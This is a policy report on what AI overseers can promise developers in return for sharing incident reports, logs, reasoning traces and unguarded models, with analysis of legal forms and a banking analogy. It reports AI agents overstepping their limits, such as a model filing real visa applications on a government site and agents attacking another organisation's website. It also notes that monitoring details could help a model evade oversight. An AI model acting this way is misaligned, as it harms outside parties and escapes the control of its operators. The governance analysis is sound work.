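# What Overseers Must Promise AI Developers in Exchange for Deep Transparency

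## Why AI companies hold information back, and what an overseer can offer

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They publish part of what they know about the safety of those models, mostly in system cards, which accompany a release and describe how the company tested the model. They keep the rest private, including records of what the models did, details of unreleased versions and tests that went badly. An overseer is a body, such as a regulator, a government testing institute or an independent auditor, that receives such non-public information to check safety. Deep transparency means disclosing much more to an overseer than the company publishes.

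Laws in California, New York and the European Union already require some kinds of reports, but a company can comply with a report that contains little detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders without access to a company's models and systems can hardly check its reports about them, so a developer could understate its risks. What overseers learn therefore depends heavily on whether the company wants to be candid.

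AI companies have ordinary business reasons to withhold information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four: trade secrets may reach competitors, news of failures may hurt the company's reputation, disclosure may increase its exposure to lawsuits and penalties, and rivals may stay out of the scheme and face none of these risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar account in its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which says that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum has an interest in gentle treatment for its members, so its claim alone is weak evidence, but companies and states in other fields have behaved as it predicts. *Beyond Predictable Paths*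 (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where worry about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds a similar problem in cyber insurance, where firms suppress forensic findings after a breach to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence.

### What deep transparency covers

Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working through a problem, before it answers. An overseer wants them because they can show that a model planned to break a rule, or suspected it was being tested, even when the answer looks harmless. They are an incomplete record of why the model acted as it did, but often the best one available. The company mainly worries that a competitor with enough traces could train its own model to imitate them.

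Output logs record what a model produced and, where it acted as an agent, which actions it took. Investigators can't reconstruct an incident without them. But the logs also contain customers' data, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can stop a company from keeping certain logs or showing them to outside investigators. Many developers are also unsure what liability they take on by documenting an incident. Many also delete logs early to save on storage or to honour their privacy policies, so an overseer that asks for logs months later may find that they no longer exist.

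Models with safeguards removed will answer requests that the public version refuses. Testers use them to measure what the model can do at its most dangerous, since a refusal reveals little about the ability behind it. Testers can also examine the safeguards themselves. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. The testers found weaknesses, which the companies then used to strengthen the classifiers. A stolen or leaked copy of an unguarded model would harm the public as well as the company, so the company also has to trust the overseer's computer security.

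Internal uses of AI matter because companies now use their best models for research, including building the next model. A faulty or compromised model could insert weaknesses into code or poison its successor's training data. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose, among other things, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, how long they run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Each disclosure reveals something sensitive. The share of computing power going to internal models reveals research strategy, and news of a sharp rise could push rivals to speed up. Details of monitoring would help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade it. Reporting a low rate of human review invites a regulator's attention.

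For most of this, the same paper proposes giving the public high-level summaries and sharing the sensitive details with trusted outsiders in confidence. It concedes that confidentiality protects a company from the public and from competitors, but cannot stop a regulator who reads the details from finding the company's practices inadequate.

That gap is widest for incidents. An overseer wants to know what failed, why, and whether the company has fixed it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that a candid report states when the company discovered the problem and what its engineers knew at the time, which are the facts a plaintiff or prosecutor would need to establish.

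Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. An overseer that collects records of them over time can see which safeguards keep almost failing. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Disclosing a near miss voluntarily is awkward for a company because the event is evidence of a weakness, and often no outsider would otherwise have learned of it.

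### What counts as a control incident

Any promise about incident reports has to state which events it covers, and US agencies now have wording to offer. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they are meant especially for models not yet released and models with reduced safeguards. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the current administration's term for AI.)

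*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys commands that a criminal hid in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

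A control near miss is an event that was not a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. If an agent found a password to a system outside its test environment and a monitor stopped it before it logged in, that would probably qualify.

Neither is the same as a cyber intrusion. Under federal law, a cybersecurity incident occurs when somebody without lawful authority endangers the secrecy, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or violates the law or a security policy. The information or system is the target of such an incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instruction. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it should have left alone has caused a control incident with no intrusion,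 and a thief who copies a model's weights has committed an intrusion with no control incident.

Hoefer applies the wording to a real case. During a test, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. The model left the space its operator had assigned to it, although no hacker was involved and it didn't break into anything. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident.

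A definition based on harm gives a different result. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "near miss" for an event that could have led to real-world harm but did not, so the visa applications would be near misses at most. If an agreement protects "near misses" without specifying what was narrowly avoided, it is unclear whether a report of such an event is protected. The federal wording also leaves a company to judge whether an action was "significant" and what its implicit limits were, and NIST, NSA and CISA leave a severity scale to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a follow-up report, likewise lists incident information sharing among the tasks still to be done.

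### When reporting pays

Suppose a company has found an incident that its overseer does not know about. Leaving conscience and law aside for a moment, it gains by reporting when

chance of action after a report × loss < chance of discovery anyway × (loss + penalty for concealment).

"Action" here means anything done against the company because of what it disclosed, such as a fine, a lawsuit or an order to withdraw a product. "Loss" is what that action costs the company. The right-hand side is what the company risks by staying silent. The secret may come out anyway, and the company would then suffer the same loss plus a further one for having hidden it.

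Suppose a company would lose 100 if reporting a problem led to action, and the chance of action is 0.6. Its expected loss from reporting is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If it stays silent, it has a 0.2 chance of being discovered, in which case it would lose the same 100 plus a concealment penalty of 50. Its expected loss from silence is therefore 0.2 × 150 = 30, so it stays silent. If the overseer can credibly cut the chance of action to 0.1, the expected loss from reporting falls to 10 and the company reports. With these numbers, reporting is the better choice whenever the chance of action is below 0.3. The figures are illustrative and not based on data, but they can be used to compare the tools an overseer has.

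| Case | Chance of action | Chance of discovery | Concealment penalty | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 30 | stays silent |
| Promise of leniency | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 30 | reports |
| Better detection | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 75 | reports |
| Heavier concealment penalty | 0.6 | 0.2 | 250 | 60 | 70 | reports |
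| Near miss no outsider saw | 0.6 | 0.05 | 50 | 60 | 7.5 | stays silent |
| The same, with leniency | 0.1 | 0.05 | 50 | 10 | 7.5 | stays silent |

Better detection or a higher penalty for concealment can therefore replace a promise, and either leaves the overseer free to punish. If everything else stays at its starting value, the chance of discovery has to pass 0.4, double its starting value, or the concealment penalty has to pass 200, four times its starting value. The penalty has to rise more because the company discounts it by the low chance of having to pay it. Where no law requires a report, there may be no penalty for silence. California officials said that a 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Without a concealment penalty, a company gains by reporting only if action after a report is less likely than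 discovery without one.

The chance that an incident is discovered depends mostly on whether it affected anyone outside the company. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, traces public knowledge of recent incidents to independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the AI firms' own disclosures. The first three could see something from outside the firms. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an extreme case. The evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and they attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, in search of answers. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no regulator had asked them to. Neely attributes this to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish. This is one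 commentator's reading of one episode, and he grants that both had reputational reasons to be open, but it fits the arithmetic. At a 0.9 chance of discovery, the expected loss is 135 from staying silent and 60 from reporting.

At the other end are events that stayed inside the company. The last two rows of the table are relevant to a dispute over how these should be reported. The Frontier Model Forum wants lesser events, including near misses, to be reported voluntarily, because broad mandatory triggers would bury the serious reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses. On these numbers, neither approach works without a promise. A voluntary scheme has to bring the chance of action below 0.075, which is close to complete protection. A mandatory scheme that offers no leniency needs a concealment penalty above 1,100, eleven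 times the loss. GovAI pairs its proposal with trial "safe harbor" arrangements, which shield a company from penalties if it reports early and candidly.

The comparison also assumes that the company knows what happened. Heavy penalties can backfire by giving a company a reason not to find out, since it cannot conceal what it does not know. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and Charnock and colleagues relay a similar concern about companies' scrutiny of their own governance. An overseer that relies on penalties therefore needs rules on what a company must test and which records it must keep. GovAI recommends rules on record-keeping.

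### Four promises and their legal forms

An overseer can make four kinds of promise, and each changes a different part of the sum.

An overseer can promise to keep a report's contents from competitors and the press, which reduces the developer's loss from reporting. If confidentiality halved that loss in the starting case, it would fall to 30, the same as the loss from staying silent.

An overseer can promise use limitation, a rule that the information may serve only stated purposes. This matters because the overseer is seldom the only party who might act on the information. Suppose that, of the 0.6 chance of action, 0.2 comes from the overseer and 0.4 from private plaintiffs and other agencies. Even if the overseer renounced all its own penalties, the cost of reporting would still be 40, and the company would stay silent. The outside share may be growing. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens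 Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the US administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

An overseer can promise protection from penalties, for instance through a no-penalty window, a fixed period in which a company that promptly and honestly reports its own problem faces a reduced penalty or none. It can also set binding rules for its own staff on who may handle the information and where they may work afterwards. These rules make the promise of confidentiality believable and guard the public against capture, the drift of an overseer towards serving the companies it oversees.

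None of the four addresses the worry that rivals won't take part. To address it, Kolt and colleagues suggest reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute safety information receive any.

A promise is worth less if the overseer can take it back, since a lawsuit or an investigation may come years after the disclosure. Suppose the company expects a 0.1 chance of action against it while the promise holds and a 0.6 chance if the overseer withdraws it. The overall chance stays under the turning point of 0.3 only if the company puts the chance of withdrawal below 0.4. So the promise's legal form matters as much as its wording. There are four legal forms, listed here from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

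A policy statement is an overseer's public account of how it intends to use its discretion. An overseer can issue one quickly, and a new head of the agency can usually replace it just as quickly. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, describes a White House task force urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If that account is right, the promise is even weaker than a policy statement, because the task force's urging does not commit the agencies to limit liability.

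A contract binds the overseer until it expires or one side ends it, and the company has a remedy if the overseer breaches it. The members of the Frontier Model Forum made such an agreement among themselves in March 2025, limiting the use of shared information to listed safety purposes. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it does not protect the company against a prosecutor, another agency or a court order. If either party can leave on short notice, the contract is hardly firmer than a policy statement.

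In the United States, a regulation is a rule that an agency makes under powers granted by the legislature. To repeal one, the agency generally must give public notice, take comments and state its reasons. A regulation applies to every company in its scope, but it cannot exceed the powers the legislature granted.

A statute is the hardest form of promise to withdraw, because only the legislature can repeal it, and it is the only form that can readily bind courts, prosecutors and private plaintiffs together. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 on aviation occurrences counts as a statute because the European Parliament and Council enacted it as law. It combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of reporters and the compulsory removal of identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* takes it as proof that a duty to report and lenient treatment can coexist, and proposes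 a similar approach for the EU's AI Act. Statutes are slow to pass, so an overseer that wants to see logs soon will have to use a contract or a policy statement. A contract's clauses on confidentiality and use should survive its termination.

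## What AI companies already share with governments, and on what terms

Developers already voluntarily let the American and British governments test some frontier models before release. Outsiders know which companies take part, but very little about what the governments promised them in return. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also require developers to report certain serious incidents.

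### Testing by the American and British institutes

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

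According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI evaluates models before their release and can assess them again afterwards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government, gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

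The announcement does not include the agreements' text or mention confidentiality, publication or withdrawal. According to the announcement, the agreements are meant to encourage companies to improve their products and to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". That last purpose has little to do with checking safety, and CAISI could cite it to justify passing test results to officials who work on trade or defence.

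A company has reason to care which officials those are. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in mid-June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take two leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. The bureau and CAISI are both part of the Commerce Department. The article does not connect the directive with CAISI's tests, but a developer that gives one Commerce office an unguarded model may still wonder what another office will do with the findings, and the announcement does not address this.

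The agreements have also proved easy to reopen. Less than two years after the first ones were signed, a new administration had brought their terms into line with its own policy. By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A company that signed in 2024 now deals with an overseer that has different priorities and informally answers to a different office.

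In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. This was apparently because the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October. A government outside the arrangement could therefore interrupt it within weeks. Neither article mentions a notice period or any remedy for the institute.

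The two articles also don't describe the institute's terms on confidentiality or use, but there is a little more evidence about publication. In the summer of 2026 the institute released test results and, according to 高's summary, warned that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks. Companies that give the institute access evidently can't count on it to keep bad results private. A new agreement should spell out details such as whether companies may read a report before it is published or ask for cuts.

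Testing of this kind gives an overseer only part of deep transparency. An overseer with access to the model can measure its capabilities directly and so relies less on the company's candour, though it must still trust that the company handed over the right version. But the overseer cannot learn from testing what the model has already done inside the company, or which safeguards nearly failed.

### The June 2026 executive order

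On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a second route for voluntary testing. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models pass a threshold and count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these partners, which receive the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

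A draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Companies seem to object to the wait itself, apart from the risk of a leak, so anyone drafting a testing agreement can expect to negotiate over the length of access.

On paper, the order comes closer to promising developers protection than CAISI's announcement does. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It defines none of them and leaves the details to a framework that the agencies were to design with developers.

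The White House has shared that framework only with the companies. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is neither classified nor public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. More than ten companies attended a closed meeting on 4 August, and 高 reports that only they received the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The companies can therefore judge whether the promises are good enough, but Congress and the public would have to accept them without seeing them.

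The framework has some known limits. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its tests as cybersecurity assessments, so they are poor evidence of other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. For now, the framework also excludes open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The order has no provision for companies to report incidents.

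Two provisions of the order weaken whatever the framework promises. Under its closing section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. If an agency broke a confidentiality requirement, the company would need some other law or a separate contract to get a remedy. By itself, the order is therefore what the previous section called a policy statement. Another section tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. That section contains no exemption for facts that a company reveals while taking part in the testing. The unpublished framework may restrict prosecutors' use of those facts, but a lawyer advising a company outside the August meeting could not know whether it does.

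A company can legally decline to take part, because the order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology whom 高 quotes, doubts that this freedom means much, calling the arrangement a system of "soft compliance" in which companies have no room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Events in June support her view. Besides the directive to Anthropic, the government got OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, each of which officials had to approve.

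Pressure like this can probably get governments access to models even if they promise little in return, because officials can easily tell whether they have that access. It works less well for logs and incident reports, where gaps are harder to spot.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump published the text the same day (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The White House presented the accord together with a further executive order (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

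The accord has four points, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a mix of internal controls and outside checks. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and how well the models' behaviour matches what the developers intended. They are also to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside evaluators are to assess each company, and an independent board committee is to review progress. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding".

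The pledges had no deadlines at first. In December the companies accepted some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Stan names SpaceX as the signatory where others name xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

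Most of the information these commitments generate will go to the company's board and to an auditor the company hires. The roadmap is the only item on the December list that a company has to announce. Neither Duball nor Stan describes a duty to show the government an auditor's findings, or rules on what the auditor must keep secret, may publish or may use the material for. The contract between the auditor and the company will presumably set those terms, and the company has more bargaining power because it is the paying client. It may also be able to dismiss an auditor whose questions it dislikes.

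These contracts are a rare chance to improve the terms of disclosure, though. Six of the largest developers each need one by the end of the year, and each auditor will act as an overseer. A clause requiring the auditor to report serious unresolved problems to a government body would improve transparency more than anything in the accounts of the accord so far.

### What companies tell each other

The agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 is between companies only. The Frontier Model Forum names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three kinds of information:

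- Vulnerabilities are flaws that someone could exploit, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attack and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and autonomous action.

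This arrangement has the most detailed public rule on use of all the voluntary ones described here. Members may use what they learn for nine listed purposes, including better safeguards, model evaluations and incident response plans. The list includes model development only when it is specific to safety. That limit is probably hard to enforce, since an engineer who has learned how a rival's model fails can't forget it when working on a commercial product. The Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but its account does not cover how members check compliance or how a member can leave. The Forum reports that sharing led to concrete safety improvements in the first year but gives no example.

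The agreement has no separate category for incidents. If an agent escaped from its test environment, members could share information about the flaw it exploited or the ability it displayed, but it is unclear whether they could share an account of who ignored which warning. Governments are not part of the agreement, although the Forum is exploring how to include them. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. A government body that joins such a scheme should therefore state in advance whether learning of an event through it counts as receiving a formal report.

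Individual companies have made a few promises directly to governments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compared company policies in 2025, found that Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, one of the lower levels in the company's own safety scale. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to the public. The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five companies. Both promises concern what a model can do, and the company decides whether its model has reached the relevant level.

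### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues set out its definition, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
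3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

The first three require harm. Under the first, even the theft of an entire model is not reportable unless someone gets hurt. The fourth can apply without harm, but it requires both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. The visa applications described in the previous section would probably not qualify, and California officials judged that the breach of Hugging Face also fell below the threshold. Most control incidents will fall outside a definition like this.

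The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office gave the deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. A developer can use one test for both states but has to report sooner to New York.

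The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. Article 73 sets reporting deadlines for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A separate code of practice gives the details for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the code is optional, but the Act requires these developers to report serious incidents whether or not they sign.

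| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, as California defines it | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
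| EU code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

California's ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and its 24-hour reports go to whichever authority is appropriate.

The European code requires the most detail. According to the Future of Life Institute, a signatory's incident report must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and what the company did to correct the problem. Signatories must also watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents they might have missed, and give users and outside parties a clear way to report them. They send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days, and keep the records for at least five years.

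This schedule partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection that short deadlines are often set as if the company had already found the root cause, which makes reports unreliable. Under the code, a company can first send what it knows and complete the analysis later, though a deadline cannot ensure that the analysis is candid.

Some duties apply before anything goes wrong. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Signatories of the European code give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. In both cases the company writes the document and selects the evidence.

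An overseer's promises therefore have to persuade developers to share information that no law requires and to be candid in mandatory reports. The table covers standing duties, which apply without a request from an authority.

| Information | What the law requires | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with deaths or other serious harm | A report within days in California, New York and the EU | Candour about causes, and detail beyond the required contents |
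| Control incidents without serious harm | A report in California and New York if the model deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose materially | Reports of nearly all the others |
| Near misses | No general duty | Nearly everything |
| Unreleased models | No duty to hand them over for testing | All access by CAISI and the British institute, and all testing under the June order |
| Models with safeguards reduced or removed | No duty to hand them over | All access |
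| Internal uses of AI | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in California | How the company uses its models, how closely people review their work, and the evidence behind the summaries |
| Reasoning traces and output logs | Signatories of the EU code keep incident records for five years | Handing over the traces and logs themselves |
| Safety evidence | A published framework in California, and a report on each model under the EU code | Failed tests, raw results and internal disagreement about them |

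## Promising to keep the information confidential

US bank examiners see far more of a company's inner workings than AI overseers do now. They read internal memos, review individual loans and judge the quality of managers. Banks can't easily refuse them, so their openness doesn't prove that confidentiality is enough by itself. But regulators and courts have long held that banks would be less frank, and examiners less blunt, if outsiders could read what they told each other. An AI overseer could copy some of the rules based on this view.

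Suppose a risk officer at a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve writes a memo warning her manager that the bank's financial model understates how much the bank would lose if interest rates rose. She writes it for the bank's own purposes, without a regulator asking for it.

### From the examiner's request to the lawsuit

When an examiner asks for the memo, the bank sends a copy. Under the Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), that copy belongs to the Federal Reserve and is confidential supervisory information, which is information that a US bank regulator creates or obtains through supervision and that neither the regulator nor the bank may freely disclose. The bank's own copy remains an ordinary business record.

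The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a similar distinction in August 2026. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a business plan, which would be confidential in the regulator's hands but not in the bank's. Whether the bank's copy is confidential would depend on why somebody wrote the document. If the risk officer had written her memo to answer an examiner's question, the proposal would make the bank's copy confidential too. In a memo titled *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), the law firm Simpson Thacher doubts that the wording settles harder cases, such as internal documents that discuss regulatory problems.

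The examiner then writes to the bank that the model needs fixing. This letter belongs to the Federal Reserve even when it is in the bank's files. The bank may show it to its own directors and staff, those of its affiliates, and its lawyers and auditors, when their work calls for it. It may also show it to contractors who need it and have agreed in writing to protect it, and it must keep a record of what they received. The bank needs written permission from the Federal Reserve's General Counsel to show the letter to nearly anyone else, including investors. The duty of secrecy therefore binds the bank as well as the regulator. A bank that thinks a criticism is unfair can't publish the letter to contest it, and many AI companies would probably dislike that restriction.

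The Federal Reserve can share the letter with other bank regulators without a request, and its General Counsel can approve written requests from law enforcement. Confidentiality therefore does not keep the letter from prosecutors unless a separate promise limits what the government may use it for.

Next, a journalist requests both documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 8 covers material in or related to examination reports on financial institutions, so it should protect both the letter and the Federal Reserve's copy of the memo. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from someone outside government. It might protect the memo, but not the examiner's own opinions.

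A bank that relies on Exemption 4 has to mark the material as confidential when submitting it. The claim generally expires after ten years unless the bank justifies a longer period. If the Federal Reserve thinks it may have to release the memo, it normally gives the bank up to ten working days to object. If it rejects the objection, it waits ten more working days before releasing anything, so the bank has time to go to court.

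Interest rates then rise, the bank's shares fall, and investors sue, alleging that the bank hid the risk. They can get the bank's copy of the memo fairly easily, because it is an ordinary business record that the bank must produce if it is relevant and no legal privilege applies. Sending a copy to the examiner doesn't change that. Otherwise, a company could hide damaging records from the people it harmed by giving its regulator copies.

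The letter is much harder to get. The bank must tell the Federal Reserve about the investors' demand. It can hand over the letter only if the Federal Reserve agrees, or if a federal court orders it after giving the Federal Reserve a chance to object. The investors have to ask the General Counsel, explain why they cannot get equivalent information elsewhere, and show a substantial need that outweighs confidentiality.

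If the General Counsel refuses, the investors can go to court, where the Federal Reserve can invoke the bank examination privilege. The leading opinion on this privilege is Judge Ginsburg's *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a bank holding company, alleged that the company had been too optimistic about its bad loans during a slump in New England property. They wanted the examiners' reports and interview notes. A lower court ordered the agencies to produce the reports, largely because the agencies had already shared them with the bank. The appeals court rejected that reasoning, since a bank has to read its report to respond to it. But it upheld the order to produce the factual parts of the notes and sent the dispute over the reports back to the lower court.

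The privilege covers an agency's opinions and recommendations but not facts. Even for opinions, a judge can override it after weighing at least five factors:

- how relevant the evidence is
- whether other evidence is available
- how serious the case is
- what part the government plays in it
- whether disclosure would make government staff more timid in future

Ginsburg adds that a court can override the privilege to expose alleged government misconduct. If a document mixes fact and opinion, the agency should black out the opinions and release the rest, according to Presnell on Privileges' *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (III)* (2022). The agency can't expand the privilege through its own regulations. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit, the same appeals court, held that a judge may not rely only on the Federal Reserve's rules about confidential supervisory information to decide whether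 documents are privileged.

The privilege also belongs to the agency, so its protection depends on the agency's willingness to defend it. In 1997 the OCC told a bank's lawyers not to produce 12 years of examination reports, even for a judge to inspect in private. In another case, described by the law firm WBK, the OCC chose not to intervene, and the court overruled the bank's objections and found that the reports contained only factual information. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, an article in a Yale law journal's bulletin, observes that secrecy is hard to preserve once a bank is fighting a private lawsuit.

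Even in banking, then, an overseer can't honestly promise that nobody else will ever see a document, but it can promise to warn the company of any demand for it, object in court and ask for a protective order limiting who may see it.

### When a lawyer wrote the memo

Now suppose the bank's lawyer wrote the memo to advise whether the bank had to tell investors about the faulty model. Attorney-client privilege would normally let the bank withhold the memo from investors. But a company usually loses that privilege if it shows the document to an outsider. Most federal appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency, so a company that shares legal advice with one agency may have to give it to everyone who sues.

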